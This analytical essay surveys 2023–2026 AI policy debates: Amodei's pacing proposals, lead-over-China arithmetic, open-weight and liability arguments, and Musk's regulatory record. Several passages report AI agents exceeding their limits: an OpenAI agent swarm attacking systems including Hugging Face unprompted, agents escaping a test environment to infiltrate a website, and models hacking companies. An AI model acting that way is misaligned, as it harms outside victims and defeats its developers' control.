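Amodei says he changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking showed that such systems could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. In the June essay, he therefore asks for binding rules modelled on aviation regulation. A qualified third party would test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

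On the scale from pledge to pause, Amodei's proposal is mandatory testing with a veto. It is slightly milder than Altman's licence, because the government would need a reason to stop a model, whereas a licensing agency could withhold permission without one. Amodei left room for stricter measures if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than an aeroplane.

### The pacing essays

Three months later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face,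 without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to its models and its training process. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
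2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some agreements of this kind risky for rival companies, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The later steps depend on the first. Customers see only the models that a company releases, so a company could promise to slow down and then quietly use an unreleased model to build the next one. An evaluator working inside the company might notice, as bank supervisors might when they work among a bank's staff. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices.

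Amodei said that pacing doesn't mean a halt, and he defended his refusal to support a pause in 2023. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time then, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compared studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models do show such behaviour, so researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. This argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it applies less to the other uses of a pause in 2023, such as giving legislatures time to act before companies had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

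Altman and Elon Musk said the same day that they agreed (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hassabis then wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). The four biggest laboratories, "which rarely agree on anything", had all declared their support within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already endorsed an open letter in which their own employees asked for the ability to slow down. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed too, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026, *AI*). Google had moved some way from its dislike of a new regulator, but Hassabis had endorsed only the general direction, not a specific law, and none of the companies'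 endorsements were binding.

The proposals became more exact on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Parekh summarises it, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and accept embedded evaluators. The government or licensed testers would examine the models, with power to block internal training as well as release. In June Amodei had asked only for power over release. A veto over training is close to the licence that Altman requested in 2023. Capability thresholds would also stop a company from training or deploying a stronger model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

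The new element is a limit on how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. Companies already use models to write code and filter data, and Amodei has no objection to that. But he thinks no company should pursue what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible. To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage proposing the waiting period in full.

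If a company has model A and finishes a much stronger model B, its researchers may still use A to design model C during the wait, but they can't yet use B. With a 60-day wait, at most about six generations a year can each help build the next, and with a 90-day wait, about four. This limit matters little while a generation takes many months to build, but it would matter a great deal if AI cut that time to a few weeks.

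Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which would allow 26 turns a year. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to competition and pressure from investors. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop outright, calculates that even if six more generations remain before humans lose control, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay available, whatever its competitors do.

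Amodei answers that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first and that its benefits would arrive later, and he believes that careful developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He also holds that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, because job candidates and customers reward them. But he admits that such a company also speeds up everyone else.

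Some of the November requests would be to Anthropic's disadvantage. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted a cheap and predictable law would have asked for the opposite on both points. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have left the states less freedom.

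### How far a lead goes

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because the Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed more. Amodei had used the same reasoning well before, when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety.

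The condition is easy to write down. Let L be the lead in months, and suppose the leader slows to a fraction r of full speed while the rival carries on at full speed. The lead then shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so it lasts

L / (1 − r) months.

With a six-month lead, American developers could run at half speed for a year, or at three-quarters speed for two years, before China caught up. Either way, the total delay is six months, the most that their lead allows. The last two columns of the table show how many complete waiting periods each lead would cover if every wait delayed progress by its full length. In practice, each wait would delay progress by less, since researchers could keep working with the older model.

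| Lead over China | Level after, at half speed | Level after, at three-quarters speed | 60-day waits covered | 90-day waits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 3 | 2 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 6 | 4 |
| 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 12 | 8 |

Amodei's figure of two years for the American lead was generous. In November 2026, according to Parekh, Amodei put the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Raschka, comparing open-weight models with Anthropic's, puts it at about three months. The September essay expresses hope for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. On these estimates, a slowdown by the democracies alone could provide that only if the lead were a full twelve months and they used all of it.

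This is why the request for tighter chip controls is integral to the plan. Suppose the controls hold China to three-quarters of full speed. If American developers slow to half speed, their six-month lead then lasts 24 months instead of 12, and they gain a year's delay instead of six months. If they slowed only to China's pace, the lead would last indefinitely. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the September essay called on Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. The November essay backs three bills with similar aims. Anthropic had taken this position since at least December 2025, when Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor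 that could let China close the gap.

The arithmetic holds only if China's progress doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers learn much from American AI models, as the follower does from the leader in Gan's model, they will slow down when the Americans do, and the lead will last longer. But espionage could end the lead overnight if an American model were stolen.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues against measuring the American lead in months. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China had one unit and spent half of it on research, the United States could match that research and still have 8.5 units for running AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks could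 make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the United States could let its lead shrink and rebuild it later, and Amodei's limit is stricter than it needs to be. But Parrack's case also depends on export controls continuing to work.

### The freeze prediction, nearly in so many words

The freeze prediction is that leaders will accept restraint that locks in the present order and laggards will refuse it. Amodei's position closely matches the first half, since he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The chip controls go beyond a freeze, because they would hold back the laggard while the leader decided how much to slow. On the second half, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently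 second, and Beijing's first response to the essay was hostile.

Among American companies, however, a law that covers only those at or near the frontier would fall mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and trailing companies could use the time to close the gap. The catch-up prediction is that leaders refuse such a limit, but Anthropic asked for one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and doubts that its chief executive should set the pace. Anthropic's six-week delay is weaker evidence against the prediction. OpenAI was about level and could carry on, so the delay set back only Anthropic and didn't reduce America's lead over China. But the delay is voluntary, and Anthropic describes its steps as experiments.

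Amodei would reply that the lead over China matters because a rival with no limits on its pace is dangerous. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, he adds, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this view, a leader that gives up its place only shifts the risk to a less careful rival.

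The model of Roussel and colleagues offers a rough check on the first half of that reply. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both states race, but only about 6 percent if the leader pauses alone, because the leader still wins more often than not. If we extend the formulas to a rival that takes twice the risk, 30 percent, and moves faster because of it, the chance of catastrophe is about 21 percent if both race and 22 percent if the leader pauses, so pausing alone does not reduce the risk.

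Amodei's reply therefore depends on how much more careless the Chinese developers would be. He asserts that they would be, and he may be right, but the incident that persuaded him to call for a slowdown involved OpenAI's agents, and he reports similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Bauschard also objects that the military half of the argument assumes China's AI will obey the state that built it, even though Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control. A larger lead would give American developers more time to be careful, but it would also give China more reason to act early. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing believed an American company was close to a decisive system, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

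## Developers, investors and suppliers that opposed binding rules

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed Altman's proposal for a licensing agency at the 16 May 2023 hearing where he made it. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. By September IBM had adopted the slogan "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms" and opposed any licensing regime. It still wanted strict rules for high-risk uses and thought both developers and the companies deploying their models should be accountable for harm.

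Some opponents of licensing wanted far less regulation than others. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted no new AI laws in September 2026, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). The table shows the opponents' other disagreements.

| Opponent | Opposed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | Licences for models | Strict rules for high-risk uses; liability for developers and deployers |
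| Marc Andreessen, investor, 2023 | Barriers that shield large AI companies from competition | Existing criminal law |
| Hugging Face, which hosts open models, 2023 | Treating open projects like commercial products | Duties in proportion to a developer's means |
| Andrew Ng, AI researcher, 2023–2024 | Rules on general-purpose models | Rules on applications |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, 2026 | Delays to releases; limits on open models | Early government access to models; outside evaluators; export controls on chips |
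| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2026 | New AI laws; a coordinated slowdown | Existing law; a halt by any company whose own product is unsafe |

### Regulating uses

The same language model can tutor a student, screen job applicants or write malicious code, so the risk depends on how people use it. Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, compared AI in June 2024 to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. By this analogy, a model's developer should not be liable when someone else misuses it, and a law regulating models would also burden people who build harmless products with them.

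The argument for regulating applications rather than models is strong for hiring, lending and medicine. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint left such applications to existing laws and agencies, though it asked for licences for the most capable models. The argument works less well against criminals, who ignore requirements such as impact assessments, and it misses harm that occurs before anyone has put a model to use. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that hundreds of its agents had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated a website (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). OpenAI was still testing the agents, so there was no application for a regulator to examine.

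### Answering for downloaded weights

Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both objected in 2024 that a rule could end open-weight releases without mentioning them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close a customer's account, but it can do neither for copies that other people run from published weights. If a law made the developer liable for whatever other people did with their copies, or required it to be able to shut every copy down, the only safe course would be not to publish the weights.

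Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argued for open source AI in an open letter of 24 July 2026, reprinted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*. The 25 signatories included IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They concede that developers cannot control model weights once they are published, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to aim any protections at demonstrated harms.

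The concession can also be used against them, because a developer that can't correct a mistake after publication has more reason to look for one beforehand, and it can foresee much of what might go wrong. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Any developer can run the same experiment before release. It can also choose what the model learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data of small models. The models then resisted long attempts to train the knowledge back in, although they could still use such material if a user supplied it.

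This suggests a narrower duty than being liable for every copy. The developer would test a version of its model with the safeguards deliberately removed, and withhold the weights if that version was too dangerous. The opponents have a good case against unlimited liability, but a much weaker one against this duty.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg writes that there are few precedents for judging the risk of biological weapons, that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge, and that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that with a model on its own servers, but not with weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

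### Security and research

Supporters of open weights also argue that publishing weights makes everyone safer. Widely used open-source software tends to be secure because many people look for its faults, and the July letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Zuckerberg's essay gives the example of Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked, which relied on open models to patch its vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, told a congressional committee in June 2023 that openness lets outsiders check what a company claims about its system. Even *BadLlama* supports his point, since the work was possible only because Meta had published the weights.

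But the comparison with open-source software is imperfect. Maintainers can fix a fault in a program and users can install the update, whereas a dangerous ability found in a published model remains in every existing copy. Closed models can be misused too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Because Anthropic controlled access to the model, it could ban the group's accounts.

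The added danger from open weights is hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that what matters is marginal risk, the harm beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. They found that nobody had measured it properly for most kinds of misuse. That was a fair criticism of the case for restrictions in 2024, but the models have become much more capable since. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models now trail closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can use that time to repair their systems. After that, attackers will have similar abilities through open-weight models, and developers won't be able to stop them by closing their accounts.

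### Who would hold the power

LeCun warned in October 2023 that a small number of companies would control AI if what he called fear-mongering succeeded. Zuckerberg (2024) likewise argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models keep power out of "the hands of a small number of companies". In their view, licensing makes this concentration of power worse because the licensing authority can limit how many companies are in the market.

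On 28 July 2026, Zuckerberg told the New York Times that tightly controlled development would mean "abandoning our values", according to ANI's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams AI Rivals Over Controlled Development* (2026). He also said that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things. The same day, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question was who would have access, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

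In the August essay, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same logic to hacking and business, and concludes that safety comes from a balance of power among many people with their own AI systems. He thinks the worst case is a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself.

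The lawyers in his example cancel each other out because each side of a case needs roughly the same skill. With a pathogen, giving both sides the same AI doesn't make their tasks equal, because the attacker has to succeed only once while the defenders have to protect everybody.

Zuckerberg raises a harder problem himself. An AI that improves itself, he writes, might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. Suppose a laboratory with 2 percent of the world's computing power achieves this. Its effective share is

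0.02 × 100 = 2,

compared with 0.98 for everyone else combined, so it outweighs the rest of the world by two to one. Anyone with more than about 1 percent of the total could do the same. Wide access to last month's model would be no protection.

He answers that several laboratories might reach this point at about the same time, and that the AI companies together could devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. But he also writes that any laboratory that doesn't give substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. His plan therefore depends on companies limiting the computing power they give to self-improvement, even though he expects competition to reward it, and he proposes nothing that would oblige them to do so. Amodei's waiting period, whatever its other faults, addresses this problem.

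Zuckerberg accepts some government involvement. He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of their models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before release without delaying public access. He argues that the United States could lose its lead if American releases were delayed by even a month, though he supports export controls that slow foreign developers. Meta's board would approve the company's safety criteria and check each release against them. Platformer objects that his essay turns safety into a question of who has power, when the urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. It also notes that Meta had created four political action committees to fight state AI rules and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

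Open weights don't remove the dependence on large companies, since somebody has to pay for the training and agree to publish the weights. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

### What compliance costs a small firm

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz argued in their "Little Tech Agenda" of July 2024 that bad government policy was the main threat to start-ups, which can't afford the lawyers and lobbyists that large companies employ. This matches the prediction that fixed compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones, which is correct when every firm has the same duty.

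The usual way to exempt small firms is a compute threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $139 million. A start-up with $5 million would fall far below a threshold set at that level and have nothing to file. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same run will cost about $17 million after six years, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller firms unless the legislature raises it.

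A threshold that exempts small firms from a rule would spare them paperwork, but the rule could still reduce their supply of models. Many build products on models that others have trained and published, as the July letter emphasises. If a rule persuaded Meta to keep its weights private, those firms would have to train a model themselves, pay a closed developer or use a Chinese model. Chinese models might also become unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving plans to ban them. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported that Huang had just said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them.

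### "A 0% chance"

Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) that the fear of AI killing everyone was unscientific because its proponents offered no testable hypothesis. LeCun said in October 2023 that the debate was premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. Ng had compared such fears in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If they were right, binding rules would be sure to impose costs but would prevent only an imaginary harm.

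Recent incidents have tested some of the hypotheses. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control such systems. The incidents show that AI agents can break into real systems when their developers never intended it, even though the agents don't learn the way a cat does. The hacks fall far short of extinction and don't show that it is likely.

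Huang answered the slowdown call mostly in the week after Amodei's September essay. At a conference on 15 September, he said that a company should pause if it notices that its product is unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He called the choice between speed and safety false. He then told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, though he also considers worries about safety legitimate (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He regards safety as an engineering problem and wants companies to have their engineers work on it.

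Someone could agree with Huang's 0%, and be certain that the world will survive 2030, but still want rules against the danger Amodei described, a swarm of agents taking over much of the internet. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees a reversal, because Huang had earlier said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible if each company judges only its own case. Amodei's real disagreement with Huang is over this condition, because he wants outsiders to check the judgement and rivals to slow down together. If only one company admits to a problem, it loses ground to those that don't look for one, and Huang doesn't explain what would stop this from discouraging companies from looking.

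### Markets and liability

Zuckerberg responded on the day of the conference, writing that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, so any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind. Companies also face "significant liability" for harm, ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported. He cited Muse, Meta's personal agent, which he said the company had held back for several months to make it safer, without first asking competitors to do the same.

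This argument has some merit. An agent that reads a customer's messages and spends money needs the customer's trust, so Meta had an obvious reason to wait. Two weeks later, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no statute required it to. Amodei himself believes that customers reward careful companies.

Customers, including criminals, want an agent that does what they ask, and the victims of a hack are usually people who never bought the product. Market pressure is weakest inside the laboratory, where there are no customers to disappoint, and OpenAI's agents escaped there during a test. Meta did delay Muse, but that was a consumer product, and only Meta knows how long it would have waited if a close competitor had been about to launch.

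Liability has a different limit, which Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and could remove the risk for $20 billion. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion and it saves money by taking the risk. Payment can also come very late. Kitson notes that Meta agreed in August 2026, years after building Facebook and Instagram, to pay billions of dollars over claims that it had made them addictive to children.

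Kitson reports that Zuckerberg called for a larger and more varied group of independent evaluators, and two weeks later he drafted an accord that included auditors. The leaders of Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", which makes it a voluntary pledge, though the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

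### The charge of capture

In June 2023 Andreessen used Yandle's terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" to describe supporters of AI regulation. The Baptists sincerely feared AI, while the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. That October Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

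Anthropic later became the main target. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused it of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. By September 2026 others had made similar charges. The investor Michael Burry called the slowdown campaign "self-serving" and argued that warnings of danger work as advertising before a company goes public, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). LeCun, who had left Meta by then, mocked Amodei for thinking in 2019 that the weak GPT-2 was too dangerous to release openly. Huang suspected "ulterior reasons" and told CBS that the laboratories really wanted an exemption from existing laws.

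The accused companies have mostly answered by pointing out who their proposals would cover. OpenAI's 2023 plan exempted projects below a high capability threshold. Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law the company supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Hassabis rejected LeCun's charge in 2023 and said it was better to discuss rules before the dangers arrived. Stan reports that at the White House lunch where executives agreed on the accord, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest.

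The exemptions are good evidence against the claim that these companies want to crush start-ups with paperwork. They do less to address the concerns of a large open-weight developer such as Meta, which would be above the threshold and would have to change how it releases models. Huang is partly right, since the companies would need some relief from competition law to agree on a slower pace. But the federal law that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026, about ten weeks after Huang's remark, would keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness and leave the states mostly free to go further, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to escape existing law. Burry's point about advertising may explain some of the warnings, but it can't easily explain a request for inspectors with the power to stop the product.

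The accusers also have commercial interests. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in the start-ups it defends. Tom's Hardware observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign the July letter. It also says that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft, which signed, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. Not all the companies that didn't sign the letter disagreed with it. The day before it appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

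## Elon Musk and xAI

Elon Musk's xAI trailed the leading developers for most of 2023 to 2026, yet Musk repeatedly supported the kind of limits that other trailing developers fought. He backed a pause in 2023, a California safety bill in 2024 and Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026. Meanwhile, xAI built computing clusters as fast as anyone and sued three US states over their AI laws.

### The pause letter

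The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The letter also called for lasting measures, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

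Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, named him on 31 March among its more than 30,000 signatories. Berkowitz was therefore wrong to write in September 2026 that Musk had "pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown". Berkowitz may have been thinking of the calls from Anthropic and from AI companies' employees that summer.

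Musk already had an AI company when he signed the letter. He had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date, though the filing didn't become public until mid-April, according to IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023). By April he had also hired engineers and bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, according to a Business Insider story from that month cited by Silicon Republic. It isn't clear whether he bought the chips before or after signing.

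The pause would have cost xAI almost nothing. Suppose the chips were Nvidia A100s, which were common at the time, and each performed 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. To match Epoch AI's estimate of the computation behind GPT-4, 10,000 of them would have needed

(2.1 × 10^25) / (10^4 × 1.2 × 10^14) ≈ 1.75 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 200 days. xAI could have run every chip for the whole six months without reaching the forbidden level. Its first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023, and xAI's own tests put it below GPT-4.

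When Musk presented xAI to the public in July 2023, he said that he would pause work on the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic and he would build it instead.

### Two rules that covered xAI

On 26 August 2024, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He described the decision as "a tough call" and said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. Two weeks earlier, xAI had released Grok-2, a competitive model but not the best one.

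The bill Musk supported could have imposed requirements on his own company. xAI was finishing Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster would pass the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released the following February, used 3.5 times the threshold. The governor vetoed the bill in September, so xAI never had to comply with it, but Musk couldn't have been sure of that when he supported it in August.

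By July 2025, when it released Grok 4, xAI had almost caught up with the leading developer. At the end of that month, xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It called other parts of the code and of the EU's AI Act "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with duties that the AI Act imposes anyway, so xAI gave up less by signing a chapter than it might seem. Still, it accepted the chapter on severe risks, which comes closest to restraining developers, when it was nearly level with the leading developer. Its practice was less impressive. It had released Grok 4 without the safety report that other frontier developers usually published with a new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it.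 xAI published the report in August.

### Suing the states

xAI has gone to court against three state laws:

- **California.** In December 2025 it challenged AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law on the ground that the public needs to know more about systems whose makers control nearly all the information about them.
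- **Colorado.** In April 2026 it challenged a law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, list its arguments: the law compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one about transparency and consumer rights, which will take effect in January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).
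- **Minnesota.** In July 2026 it challenged the first state ban on "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures (ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) covers the filing). The penalty is $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and that xAI appealed the same day.

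Musk's suits over these laws can be consistent with his endorsement of a slowdown. None of the laws limits how capable a model may be or when a developer may release it, and none of the three suits challenges SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic supported. A person can want the state to restrain superintelligence without wanting it to regulate training-data summaries. However, the suits show that Musk's support for regulation, which he has often stated in general terms, is narrow in practice.

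### The order that Trump didn't sign

The evidence on lobbying is less clear. On 21 May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order that would have let developers voluntarily give the government up to 90 days' access to powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the arrangement, while Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks led a late push against it. The Washington Post also reported that calls from the three men had persuaded Trump to cancel.

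Musk denied this. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, he wrote, "I still don't know what was in that executive order," and added that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but that doesn't settle whether Musk's came before the decision. One of its sources said Trump declined mainly because he himself dislikes regulation. The episode is weak evidence of Musk's view of binding limits, since the order was voluntary and his part in its collapse is disputed.

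### Behind again

In September 2025 Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". By July 2026 he had admitted that he was "clearly wrong" and that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026). In August xAI, by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, was 6 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index.

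Anthropic had also become his customer. According to figures in the Star-Telegram, it was renting Colossus 1, which had grown to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, for roughly $1.25 billion a month.

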